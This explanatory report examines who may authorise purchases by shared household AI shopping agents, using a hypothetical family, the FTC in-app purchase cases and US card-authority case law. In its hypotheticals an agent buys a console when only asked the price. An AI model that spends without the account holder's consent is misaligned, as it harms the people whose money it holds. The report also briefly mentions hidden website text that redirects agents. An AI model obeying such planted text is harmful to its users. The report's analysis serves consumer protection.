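# Whose instructions should an AI agent follow when it can spend a household's money?

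## The people who give orders to a household buying agent

A purchasing agent is an AI system that takes a spoken or typed request in ordinary language, finds a product and pays for it with stored payment details. The account holder is the person whose card or bank account the agent spends from. In many homes the account holder is one of several people who can talk to the agent, since a speaker on a kitchen counter responds to whoever is in the kitchen.

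Banks define the category more narrowly. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for American retail banks, uses "agentic" only for systems that weigh options and decide for themselves, such as one told to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. It excludes autopay and purchase orders that run automatically when a fixed condition is met. A standing instruction to buy one named pair of headphones at 30% off might not count under this definition, though it spends the same money. The paper also notes that the consumer agrees in advance, on conditions, and takes no active part at the moment of payment, which matters more in a household. To find out what the account holder agreed to, a bank or judge must go back to an earlier conversation, and may first have to establish whose conversation it was.

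### Agents that already buy

Alexa+, the version of Amazon's voice assistant that runs on large language models, is the clearest example of an agent that a whole household shares. Amazon opened it to customers across the United States in early February 2026. A month later Moz Thomas, an Amazon director, told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) that tens of millions of Prime members were using it, and that customers were completing three times as many purchases on devices as with the earlier Alexa. Thomas gave no base figure, so purchases may have tripled from a small number. Thomas also called the assistant "built for the whole household, not just one person".

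In May 2026 Amazon merged its shopping chatbot, Rufus, into Alexa under the name Alexa for Shopping, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*. A customer can tell it to buy an item when the price falls to a target, and Amazon then charges the default payment method. Automatic buying requires a Prime membership and covers only goods that Amazon itself ships, according to Techlicious. Another feature, Scheduled Actions, fills a cart each month but leaves the customer to review it and check out. The service has since reached Canada, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026). Some American customers can also try it by text message, by invitation, as Tate (2026) reported in *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon*.

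Meta's rival agent, Muse, runs on one person's phone. It launched in September and can browse, choose and check out for a shopper (Sataua, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, 2026). More than 10 million people had used it by late October, according to Osmonbekov (*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). Meta says each purchase needs separate approval, even if the shopper has saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). In November, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, unveiled a Wallet that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets, according to Wahba (*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 2026).

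Estimates of how much people use shopping agents depend on what is counted. Amazon says that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in twelve months, as Constantin (2026) reported at the end of October in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*. Some of those customers may only have asked a question about a product, and the total presumably includes users of Rufus, since the new name dates only from May. Purchases that an agent completes on its own are still rare. They made up less than 1% of transactions on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Over the same weekend, the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders, about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of every kind that it handled in the same period a year earlier (Landymore, 2026,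 *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*).

Even so, agent orders are growing rapidly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own merchant network, reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Stripe and Forter mainly count orders from general agents such as Muse, and probably miss most of Alexa's purchases in Amazon's own store. None of these figures separates the account holder's orders from other people's, so they don't show how often a partner or child places the order.

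### The path of an order

Suppose someone in a kitchen asks a smart speaker for milk, bread and eggs. The agent turns the speech into text and selects products that match. The platform, the company that supplies the agent and holds the payment details, adds the account's default card and delivery address and sends the order to a merchant. The merchant, usually through a payment processor, requests the money over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network passes the request to the issuer, the bank or company that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds.

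One company may fill several of these roles. When Alexa buys from Amazon's own stock, Amazon is both platform and merchant. With its "Buy For Me" button, Amazon makes the whole purchase on another shop's website, using the customer's primary address and credit card. Muse adds another party between itself and the shop, Stripe's digital wallet Link. According to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026), Link takes the shopper's approval in the chat, pays directly at more than a million businesses, and issues a virtual card (a substitute card number) for shops that do not support it. At shops that run on Shopify's software, Muse is to use Shopify's own checkout, Shop Pay, according to Albu's *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (2026).

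Information about who gave the order is lost as a purchase moves from the agent to the bank. Only the agent hears the speaker's voice. The platform knows the account and the device. The merchant receives a name, an address and a payment, and may not learn that software placed the order, since only 20% of the agent orders that Forter tracked in the week of Black Friday went through a protocol made for such purchases. The card issuer, which will get the first complaint, sees a valid card, an amount and a shop. Unless someone earlier in the chain records who asked and passes that record on, the bank can't tell a child's order from a parent's.

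### One household and three orders

In an invented household, Ana holds the account, and her credit card is the default for the kitchen speaker. Ben, her partner, has ordered the weekly food through it for a year, and Ana has paid the bills without comment. Cleo, aged nine, uses it for music and homework. A paid carer comes in to look after Ana's mother, and Ana has told the carer to order food for her mother when the fridge runs low. A visitor is staying for the weekend.

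The speaker receives three orders: $18 of groceries, $60 of video game credits and a $600 games console. Any adult in the house might order the groceries without much thought. The credits arrive at once, and Cleo can spend them before anyone notices. Most couples would discuss the console before buying it because of its price, but it can be returned.

Any of these orders can raise four questions, which people often confuse. Two of them concern authentication, which means checking that a person is who they appear or claim to be, and authority, which is what that person may order. A perfect voice-recognition system could establish that the speaker was Cleo, but not whether Cleo may spend $60.

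Consent is narrower than authority because it concerns one charge. The strictest form, express informed consent, requires the account holder to clearly agree to the charge after learning what it will be. Ben can have authority to buy food even though Ana never heard about this $18 charge. Muse's approval step is meant to obtain consent, but it works only if the right person approves, and a tap from Cleo on Ana's unlocked phone looks the same as a tap from Ana.

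Law and contract determine who is liable for a loss when permission or consent was missing, and that can be someone who did nothing wrong. Michelle (2026) reported in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that major American banks have begun warning customers that they may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

The first three questions can come apart in almost any combination:

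| What happens | Does the agent know who is speaking? | May that person order this? | Did Ana agree to the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben orders the groceries with a heavy cold | No | Yes, by long practice | Not to this charge in particular |
| Cleo orders the game currency | Yes | No | No |
| Ana asks the price of the console and the agent buys it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The carer orders $18 of groceries to take home | Yes | No, only food for Ana's mother | No |

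The carer's order is the hardest for a machine to judge. The voice, products and price all match an order Ana would have been happy to pay for. The only difference is the purpose, which the agent cannot observe.

### What counts as authority

Actual authority is permission the account holder really gave. It is express when she gave it in words, as Ana did with the carer, and it covers only what a fair reading of those words allows.

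Implied authority is actual authority that the account holder gave by conduct. Ana never told Ben that he could order the food, but she has paid the bills for a year without comment, and that amounts to permission for the next $18 order. It would be hard to read the same conduct as permission for a $600 console.

Apparent authority is a person's power to bind an account holder because her own conduct led others to reasonably believe that he had her permission. It can outlast real permission. If Ana tells Ben on Sunday to stop ordering and tells nobody else, a grocer who has filled his orders for a year may still be able to hold her to an order he places on Monday. The grocer's belief must rest on something Ana did, so Ben's own assurance would not be enough.

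Apparent authority is hard to apply to a purchasing agent. It requires that somebody observed the account holder's conduct and formed a belief about the person giving the order. An online merchant that receives Ana's card details forms no belief about Ben, because it does not know that he exists. The platform has a better argument, which is that Ana presented everyone in a shared room as a buyer by putting a speaker with a stored card there. Ana could reply that people also keep such speakers for music and timers, and that the platform chose to make them sell things. Her reply is stronger against a company that markets its assistant to the whole household, because that company expects to hear from people who do not own the card and has less reason to assume that each of them may use it.

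### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes the agent misreads the account holder. Ana orders something with her own money, which she is allowed to spend, and the wrong thing arrives. In autumn 2026 Visa told 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips for each agent. Wahba reported that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask. The other 43% includes trips on which the agent bought nothing, so it is not a rate of wrong purchases. A reviewer for Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* found that Alexa+ got both the home address and the destination wrong on an Uber order, then recited the correct home address when asked for it. In disputes of this kind it is clear who gave the order, and the argument is about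 what Ana said and whether it covered the charge.

An outsider can also get the agent to follow an order. A thief may log in with Ana's password or imitate her voice, and a dishonest website may carry hidden text that redirects an agent reading it. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. The outsider plainly has no authority, so the remaining dispute is over whose security failed and who should bear the loss.

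The harder failure, and the main subject here, occurs when the agent obeys someone in the home other than Ana. This can happen even when the agent hears the words correctly, finds the right product and charges the card that Ana stored. The person giving the order is someone she lives with, employs or invited in, and may have permission for some orders but not others. The visitor is nearly a stranger but still belongs in this group because Ana let them into the room with the smart speaker, whereas someone shouting through the window is an outsider.

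Several features of current products make such orders easier. Alexa+ does not let people switch between accounts on a device, and one setup Amazon recommends to families is to register every device to a single account, with a profile for each member. On the larger Echo Show screens, anyone within reach can tap to complete a purchase, according to Engadget's *Amazon is rolling out new shopping features for Alexa+*. In Amazon's launch example, a parent sets a price alert for a laptop in the phone app, and days later the Echo announces the lower price and the parent tells it to buy. In a shared kitchen, Ben or Cleo may be the first to hear that announcement, which is in effect an offer to place the order. Since June 2026, Alexa+ users have also been able to order a pizza or buy concert tickets from inside an advertisement, according to Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026).

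Better speech recognition has meanwhile removed an accidental barrier to children's purchases. The Consumer Reports reviewer found the old Alexa terrible at understanding their five-year-old son, whose pauses and repeated words regularly confused it. Alexa+ understood him almost every time. This is one family's experience, but it fits what newer language models do well, and it is directly relevant to Cleo. An assistant that couldn't understand a small child couldn't sell the child anything, so parental settings now have to prevent purchases that poor speech recognition used to block.

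## Getting the account holder's consent: the app-store cases on children's purchases

Cleo's $60 order for game credits resembles the purchases that led regulators to ask what counts as a parent's consent. In the early 2010s, games on phones and tablets began selling virtual goods such as coins or acorns during play and charging them to the card stored on the device. Often a child was playing and the card belonged to a parent. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon, which ran the app stores and billed customers for the purchases.

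All three cases rest on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The FTC did not have to prove that a company meant to cheat anyone. It asked only whether the company had obtained the account holder's consent before billing her, not whether a child had apparent authority to bind a parent. Apple and Google settled, so only the Amazon case produced a court's ruling on the test.

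### Apple's fifteen minutes

When a child playing on an iPad tried to buy something, the screen asked for the password to the parent's iTunes account. If the parent typed it, Apple treated it as approval of that purchase and any others in the next fifteen minutes, but the prompt did not explain either effect. Before March 2011, typing the password to install an app also allowed fifteen minutes of purchases. Items cost from 99 cents to $99.99 each, and Apple kept 30%. According to the Federal Register's *Apple Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2014), the FTC alleged at least tens of thousands of complaints about children's purchases, and one family's bill reached $2,600.

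The settlement gave Apple until March 31, 2014 to start obtaining express informed consent. Under the order, the account holder must communicate approval through an act such as entering a password, close in time to both the purchase and a clear statement of the important facts about the charge. Apple must design this step so that the person approving is likely to be the account holder and not the child, and must let customers withdraw consent to future charges at any time. The order lasts twenty years.

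One of its terms would work badly for a shared kitchen speaker. Apple has to show the explanation only once per device, which is reasonable for a phone with one owner. On a shared speaker, Ben might hear it in the first week and Ana might never hear it.

Apple also had to refund children's unauthorised charges in full, paying at least $32.5 million. If it refunded less than that within a year, it had to pay the difference to the FTC (FTC, 2014). Apple had 14 days to pay an eligible customer who asked for a refund, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2014).

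Commissioner Joshua Wright cast the only vote against the settlement. He accepted that some parents had lost money, but thought they were a tiny group. Apple had announced its 50 billionth app download in 2013, so even 200,000 complaints would be four per million downloads. Wright then assumed that unauthorised purchases totalled $325 million, ten times the settlement. That would be about 0.06% of Apple's total sales over five years, 0.08% of its device sales and 4.6% of its App Store sales.

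Wright used the 0.08% to estimate how much irritation a fuller prompt could cause before it did more harm than good. He assumed that 0.08% of customers seek a refund and that each spends half an hour on it, worth $11.95 at average American wages. A fuller prompt would save them that time but slightly bother everyone else. On these assumptions, the prompt would do more harm than good if it cost the other customers more than Y each on average, where 0.0008 × $11.95 = 0.9992 × Y, which makes Y about one cent.

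This result depends heavily on the 0.08%. Device sales include the price of every iPhone, so they are of little use in estimating how many game purchases lacked a parent's consent. If we put Wright's own App Store figure of 4.6% into the same formula, the break-even cost rises to about 58 cents, which seems a lot for reading a few extra words. The formula also assumes that every affected parent notices the charge and recovers the money.

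Ramirez and Brill (2014), in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill*, replied for the majority that a comparison with all downloads is no measure of the harm to parents whose children play these games. They added that a company with a vast number of customers may not injure many of them just because they are a small percentage of the total. They also thought that complaints understated the harm, because Apple's policy made all sales final and many parents would not bother to dispute a small charge.

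The two sides also disagreed about what parents could have done. Wright pointed out that Apple explained the window in its terms and conditions, emailed receipts and offered settings that turned purchases off. He thought a parent who was asked for a password during a game should have looked into why. Ramirez and Brill answered that people cannot protect themselves from a practice nobody has told them about, and that a passage in the terms and conditions was not adequate notice.

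Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen, who voted with the majority, identified what seems to be the main flaw in Wright's dissent. He had weighed the harm against the benefits of Apple's whole platform. The FTC objected only to Apple's failure to disclose the fifteen-minute window, so he should have weighed the harm against the benefits of not disclosing it, which were small. The order still lets Apple bill for several purchases after one password, provided it first tells the account holder that she is approving this.

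Wright's concern about interruptions applies more strongly to purchasing agents, because people use an agent to avoid dealing with each purchase. An agent that asked Ana about every carton of milk would be of little use. The Apple order allows broader approvals, but Ana has to know how broad they are when she gives them.

### Google's thirty minutes

Google's case followed the same pattern. The FTC alleged that when Google introduced in-app purchases in 2011, it billed for them without asking for a password. In 2012 it added a password box, but the box gave no details of the charge, and Google did not disclose that entering the password allowed further purchases without it for thirty minutes. Google settled in September 2014 under an order that required it to obtain express informed consent and refund at least $19 million. The law firm Davis+Gilbert later incorrectly described the sum as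 "up to" $19 million.

### Amazon's changing prompts

Amazon introduced in-app purchases in November 2011. Within a month, according to the FTC's account of its complaint, an Amazon project manager acknowledged that the process left parents out. Amazon then revised its prompts repeatedly. The main sources for the changes below are Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases* (2016) and the FTC's account.

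| Date | When Amazon asked for approval | What a child could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Only if the parent had switched on parental controls | Anything |
| March 2012 | For a single purchase of $20 or more | Any number of cheaper items |
| February 2013 | For a purchase over $20, a second purchase within five minutes, or any purchase with parental controls on | A first cheap item, or more items after a parent had typed one password |
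| Mid-2013 | For every first purchase inside an app | More items after the first password |
| June 2014 | Amazon began to obtain informed consent on newer devices | Purchases on some older devices |

The $20 threshold was a poor safeguard because Amazon did not add purchases together. It would have stopped Cleo from buying $60 of credits in one order, but not in four orders of $15. Amazon explained the figure in an internal document by noting that an unprotected $99 purchase would upset parents more than a $20 one.

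Amazon's 2013 changes repeated Apple's mistake. After a parent typed a password for one purchase, a child could often keep buying for a period that the FTC put at 15 minutes to an hour. Amazon did not disclose this period. It had known since August 2012 that the agency was investigating.

Amazon refused to settle, and the FTC sued in July 2014. The company argued that "express informed consent" was a standard invented for the case. Judge John Coughenour of the federal court in Seattle disagreed and let the case go ahead, Courthouse News reported. In April 2016 he found Amazon liable without a trial.

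### How the court applied the unfairness test

Judge Coughenour found that Amazon had caused substantial injury, citing the millions of dollars it had billed without any mechanism for consent and thousands of custom
complaints, according to Carrier Management (2016). Amazon argued that its customers had lost nothing because it gave refunds freely. The judge rejected this because a refund helps only a parent who notices the charge, and many never learned that they had bought anything. He also counted the time customers spent getting refunds as an injury. In the FTC's extracts from the opinion, he noted that a company can injure consumers without deceiving them, by imposing a practice they did not bargain for.

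The second part of the test is whether customers could reasonably have avoided the injury. Amazon argued that a reasonable customer would have seen the danger and avoided it. But the apps were labeled "FREE", and most people did not know that a free game could include things to buy. Amazon later added the words "In-App Purchasing" to each app's page, but they were in small type, and it was not obvious that they linked to an explanation.

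The password prompts did not help Amazon either, because Amazon did not disclose in them that entering a password once could allow several charges. A typed password is evidence only that someone who knew it approved the purchase on the screen. In the terms used earlier, Amazon treated a form of authentication as consent to any charges that followed.

On the third part, Amazon claimed that customers benefited from a smooth, fast process. Coughenour was willing to assume that they liked one, but saw no conflict between that and asking for consent. One clear notice and request at the start might even have been smoother than Amazon's prompts, which appeared somewhat unpredictably. The reasoning applies easily to a voice assistant, which could explain its buying rules to Ana once during setup and then follow them.

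The case was about children, but the judge's description of the unfair practice covered all in-app charges that "account users" had made without express, informed authorisation, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Judge says Amazon must refund parents for in-app purchases made by children*. An adult can be an account user too, so the same reasoning could apply if Ben or the visitor bought something without Ana's consent.

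### What Amazon had to do

Judge Coughenour refused the FTC's request for an injunction. Amazon had already changed its process, and Hunton reported that he saw no real danger of a repeat. According to Davis+Gilbert, some risk remained on first-generation Kindle devices, but not enough to justify a court order. Amazon, unlike Apple, was therefore not ordered to obtain consent in future.

Refunds took longer to settle. The FTC estimated unauthorised charges at $86 million and asked for a lump sum of $26.5 million. Fortune (2016) reported that in November 2016 the judge instead told Amazon to notify parents and pay those who claimed. Both sides appealed, and Coughenour, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2017), suspended the refunds because Amazon could not have recovered the money from customers if it won its appeal. After both sides dropped their appeals, the U.S. District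 Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc*, gave Amazon until June 1, 2017 to open a year-long claims process. More than $70 million of charges were eligible, but parents who never claimed got nothing.

Because the appeals ended, the ruling also remains the view of one trial judge. Other courts may find its reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Amazon had planned to argue on appeal, among other things, that its refund policy made the harm avoidable, and to rely on Wright's dissent in the Apple case. Coughenour still disagreed in the 2017 order, but conceded that there was "a small amount of room for debate".

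The FTC would also find such refunds harder to win today. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had long used to seek refunds directly in court does not authorize them. The agency can still obtain money through settlements, under certain other statutes, or through a slower administrative process. Ana cannot sue under section 5 herself, because only the FTC can enforce it.

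### Cancelling the purchase because the buyer was a child

A family that wants its own money back may also have an argument under contract law. A minor can usually disaffirm a contract, which means cancelling it because he or she was a minor when making it. Two families tried this against Facebook, and the opinion by Wilken (2012) in *I.B. ex rel. Fife v. Facebook, Inc* describes their allegations.

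In October 2011 a boy identified as I.B. asked his mother, Glynnis Bohannon, if he could spend $20 on Facebook with her credit card, and gave her $20 in cash. He bought Facebook Credits, a virtual currency, for a game called Ninja Saga. Facebook stored the card, and I.B. kept buying things in the game, believing he was spending game money. The charges on his mother's card reached several hundred dollars. A second child, J.W., took his parents' debit card without permission and ran up more than $1,000 in charges. Facebook refunded $59.90, then refused to refund the rest because more than 90 days had passed.

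I.B.'s case is a closer match for a household agent than J.W.'s. J.W. never had permission, while I.B.'s mother had agreed to one purchase of a stated amount, and the stored card then allowed him to make more purchases.

Facebook asked the court to dismiss the claims. At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. The children's main claims survived. Under California law a minor can cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Facebook objected that I.B. had already used what he bought, but Wilken held that a child may cancel without giving anything back, since a business that deals with a child does so at its own risk.

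Facebook also argued that children cannot recover their parents' money. The cases it cited involved parents who had knowingly agreed to pay, for example by signing a loan for a son's car. Here the parents alleged that they had not known about the purchases, so Judge Wilken let the claim continue. Wilken also let the children argue that the contracts were void from the start. California bars minors from making contracts about property outside their immediate possession or control, and their parents' money may have been such property.

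The parents' own claims to cancel failed because the right to cancel belongs to the child, who must act through a representative. Wilken also dismissed the claim under the federal law on electronic bank transfers, but the families could refile it if they identified the provision Facebook had broken. She did not dismiss the claim that Facebook acted unfairly by telling children that all sales were final.

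The case ended in a settlement that the court approved in May 2016. A year earlier the court had allowed the children to sue as a class for a change in Facebook's practices but not for money, according to *Refunds for Minors, Parents, and Guardians for Purchases of Facebook Credits*, a page on the website of Benjamin Edelman, one of the lawyers for the class. Facebook agreed to follow California law on refunds to minors, to let users state on its refund form that the buyer was a minor, and to have specially trained staff handle those requests. Each family still had to apply for its own refund.

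Disaffirmance would give Ana only limited help. It would not cover purchases by Ben, the carer or an adult visitor. It fits awkwardly even for Cleo, because I.B. and J.W. had their own Facebook accounts, while the speaker would place Cleo's order through Ana's. A platform could say that its contract was with Ana, who is an adult and cannot cancel on grounds of age. Ana would then have to show that she never agreed to the purchase, so the dispute would again be about consent. Balasubramani, in *Minors’ Suit Over Facebook Credits Survives in Part*, noted the converse problem for Facebook. Asking for a password at every purchase might protect a merchant, but perhaps not reliably, since the contract was with the child and the parent was arguably not a party to it.

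### Later cases and the app-store laws

The FTC has continued to bring cases about charges in games. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC alleged that the game's button layout led players to buy things by accident, and that until 2018 children could buy its currency with a stored card without any action by a parent. Epic had also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The settlement forbids this, so a parent can more safely dispute a charge.

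In January 2025 the company behind Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes (paid prizes with random contents) to players under 16 without a parent's consent. The consent requirement in the Apple order protects the person whose money is at stake, while this one protects the child and would apply even if a 15-year-old paid with her own debit card.

Amazon's largest consent case, settled in 2025, concerned Prime subscriptions rather than children's purchases. The company settled claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their agreement and made it hard to leave. According to the FTC, the settlement included a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for an estimated 35 million customers. The agency could seek the penalty because it relied on a statute about online subscriptions; section 5 alone does not allow civil penalties for a first violation.

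Several states have meanwhile passed laws requiring app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in one. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. The Texas act is especially strict because it requires separate consent for each download or purchase, which rules out a window in which one approval covers several purchases.

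A federal judge blocked the Texas act on December 23, 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. Texas appealed. As first passed, Utah's main duties were to begin in May 2026 and Louisiana's in July 2026, though amendments and lawsuits can change such dates. California's milder law, due to start in January 2027, gives app developers a signal of the user's age range but doesn't require a parent to approve each purchase. All these laws cover software for phones, tablets and computers, so they probably wouldn't apply to groceries ordered through a smart speaker.

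### Testing an agent's request for approval

The Apple order and the Amazon judgment suggest four questions about any agent that asks for approval before it spends: who is asked, what they are told, how long their approval lasts and how they can withdraw it. Neither decision was about AI, so applying them to a purchasing agent is an inference.

The agent should direct its request to the account holder. Apple's order requires a step designed to reach the right person, but not certainty that it does. A request sent to Ana's locked phone meets that standard, even if Cleo has secretly learned the code. Asking everyone in the kitchen would meet it only if the agent had a way to tell that Ana answered.

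The agent also has to tell Ana the price and what she is buying. If her approval will cover later purchases, the agent has to tell her so before she answers. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a refund policy that she discovers afterwards.

No American rule sets a general limit on how long an approval may last. The FTC objected to windows of fifteen minutes, thirty minutes and an hour because the companies had not disclosed them. A time limit is weaker protection with a household agent, though. In the Apple case the parent at least knew that the child was playing a game, whereas a speaker connected to a large online store could sell Cleo a bicycle, a console or credits within the same fifteen minutes. The important facts about such an approval should therefore include a maximum amount and the kinds of goods it covers.

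Suppose Ana approves $18 of groceries at 6:00, and at 6:10 Cleo asks for $60 of game credits. If the agent asked Ana only about the groceries but treated her approval as covering any purchase in the next fifteen minutes, it has done what Apple did. Ana has not consented to the $60 purchase, even if the agent reliably recognised her voice at 6:00.

The answer is less certain if the agent had told Ana that anyone in the room could buy things for the next fifteen minutes, and she had agreed. The Apple order allows one approval to cover several charges on those terms, so the platform could argue that she had accepted the risk. Ana could answer that she thought she was approving food, and that nobody had mentioned game credits or an amount as high as $60. Her argument seems the better one, but no court has decided the question. If the agent had instead asked her to approve up to $40 of groceries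 over fifteen minutes, Cleo's $60 order for game credits would clearly fall outside that approval, and the agent would have to ask again.

Ana could also have changed her mind. If she tells the speaker at 6:05 to stop buying, the agent must refuse Cleo's purchase at 6:10, even though the window is still open. If she waits until 6:11, she is too late, because withdrawing consent under the Apple order affects only future charges. Cleo may also have spent the credits by then. Ana would have to ask for a refund on the ground that she never agreed to the purchase.

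## Deciding whether a relative's order binds the cardholder: American cases

The app-store cases set out what a company must do before it bills Ana. But if she disputes the charge for Ben's $600 console with her card issuer, the outcome depends on whether Ben had authority to use the card. American courts have ruled on many such disputes over cards that people gave to employees, friends and spouses, and the cardholder usually lost.

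### Why agency law decides card disputes

The Truth in Lending Act, the federal law on consumer credit, sharply limits what a cardholder owes for "unauthorized use" of a credit card; other rules cover debit cards. A use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc.* (2004), a company pointed out that it had gained nothing from the jewellery and clothes an employee bought. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, called this irrelevant because the employee had apparent authority.

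The benefit requirement could matter a good deal in a shared home. If the whole family eats the groceries, the issuer can argue that Ana benefited, so the charge was not "unauthorized", no matter who ordered them. Ana has a stronger case if the charge was for a game console that only Ben uses.

Congress did not define authority. Under *Comment for 1026.12*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the credit-card rules, state or other applicable law determines whether a person has it. Courts therefore turn to the general law of agency, which covers when one person can bind another. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of that law, apparent authority has three elements. The principal (here Ana) must have done or said something that indicates another person may act for her. A third party must reasonably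 believe that the person has authority. That belief must be traceable to what the principal did or said.

Under the last element, Ben's own assurance that Ana has approved the console cannot bind her. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, provides that apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent."

A private conversation can settle whether Ben had actual authority without settling whether he had apparent authority, because no one at the shop or bank heard it. Cleo's age would not necessarily protect Ana either. Under the Restatement, anyone can ordinarily be given power to act for another person, so a child whom Ana sends to buy milk can bind her.

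### Cards lent for one purpose

In the Second Circuit's *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc.* (1991), a company had a card for buying fuel for a leased corporate jet. One of its officers chose Fred Jay Schley, who worked for the firm that maintained the jet, as chief pilot and let him use the card. The officer testified that he had told Schley to buy fuel only for the company's own flights. In about six months, Schley also charged just over $89,000 in fuel for other clients' charter flights.

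The judges could not determine from the record whether Schley had actual permission to buy the charter fuel, but they held the company liable because he had apparent authority. Pilots customarily carried such cards, this one bore the jet's registration number, and Schley had bought fuel for the same jet with the company's permission. The only difference between a permitted purchase and a forbidden one was who the passengers were, and the fuel sellers could not infer Schley's instructions from that.

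The court left open whether lending a card for one purpose always creates apparent authority for other purchases. Several state courts had already said that it does. They followed a 1978 Alabama decision, *Martin v. American Express*, in which a cardholder had to pay a business associate's charges despite having told him to stay under $500.

*Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (District of Columbia Court of Appeals, 1995) shows the limit of that reasoning. Paul Stieger gave his Visa card to a Ms. Garrett so that she could rent a car and stay in a hotel on a business trip. She also bought other things. Stieger's signature had worn off the back of the card, so she signed it "P. Stieger". She signed that name on the slips for thirteen of the fifteen disputed charges and her own name on the other two.

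Stieger had to pay the thirteen charges because he had handed over the card and the matching signatures made it reasonable for merchants to accept it. He did not have to pay the other two because a merchant who saw a different name had reason to doubt Garrett's authority and no other evidence of it. Stieger had already won a separate $3,200 judgment against Garrett, but he collected only $750 before she disappeared.

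Judge Ruiz, dissenting, objected that the merchants had relied on Garrett's forgery. Stieger never allowed Garrett to sign the card, and a principal is responsible only for appearances he created. This seems right as a reading of agency law, because Stieger did the same thing for all fifteen charges, and the thirteen differed from the other two only in the name Garrett chose to sign. Ruiz also noted that the Act requires the issuer to provide a way to identify the authorised user. She thought that if signatures are too easy to fake, the issuer should improve the system or absorb the loss.

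The judges did agree that a limit counts if the seller knows about it. Stieger had written to the car company and the hotel to authorise Garrett's charges, and the majority accepted that a limit in such a letter would cap his liability if the company had the letter when she paid. He said his letter to the hotel set a limit of $350, but he could not produce a copy, and he lost on that charge.

It also matters whether the cardholder took the card back. The majority cited an Oregon case, *Vaughn v. United States National Bank*, in which a man had given someone his card and PIN for particular purchases. That person later stole the card and withdrew cash, and the cardholder owed nothing for the withdrawals. Ana's card, by contrast, stays stored in the speaker after the carer's first permitted order, so the carer can order again without having to take it.

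### Telling the bank that permission has ended

In *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones* (1983), the Supreme Court of Utah combined the cases of two women whose marriages had broken down. Betty Jones had asked the bank for cards in her husband's name. In November 1977 she sent two letters saying she would no longer honour his charges. The bank revoked the accounts and asked for the cards back, but both spouses kept theirs and went on spending. By the time Jones gave up her cards in March 1978, the balance was $2,685.70. Gloria Harlan added her husband to her account in 1979. After they separated, she asked the bank to close the account or refuse him credit, but more charges followed before she returned her own card.

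The court held both women liable by three votes to two. The husbands carried cards with their own names and signatures, and a letter to the bank did not change anything a merchant could see. The majority thought that notifying the issuer under the Act only frees a cardholder from the small sum she might otherwise owe for unauthorised use, and does not make an authorised use unauthorised. The women could end their liability only by returning the cards and closing the accounts.

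Justice Durham, dissenting, argued that the bank's belief should count because the bank was demanding the money. After reading the letters, it could not have believed that the husbands still had permission. It could also block the account and issue a new number, whereas a wife may have no way to get a card back from an estranged husband. Durham cited a 1980 order in which the FTC told Shell Oil to stop holding cardholders liable for a former user's purchases once the cardholders had given notice.

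The federal commentary now matches Durham. Under the CFPB comment, the cardholder is liable when a family member goes beyond the permission given, unless she has notified the creditor that this person may no longer use the card. The CFPB's consumer page *What is an unauthorized use of a credit card?* says the same and adds that the company may then issue a new card.

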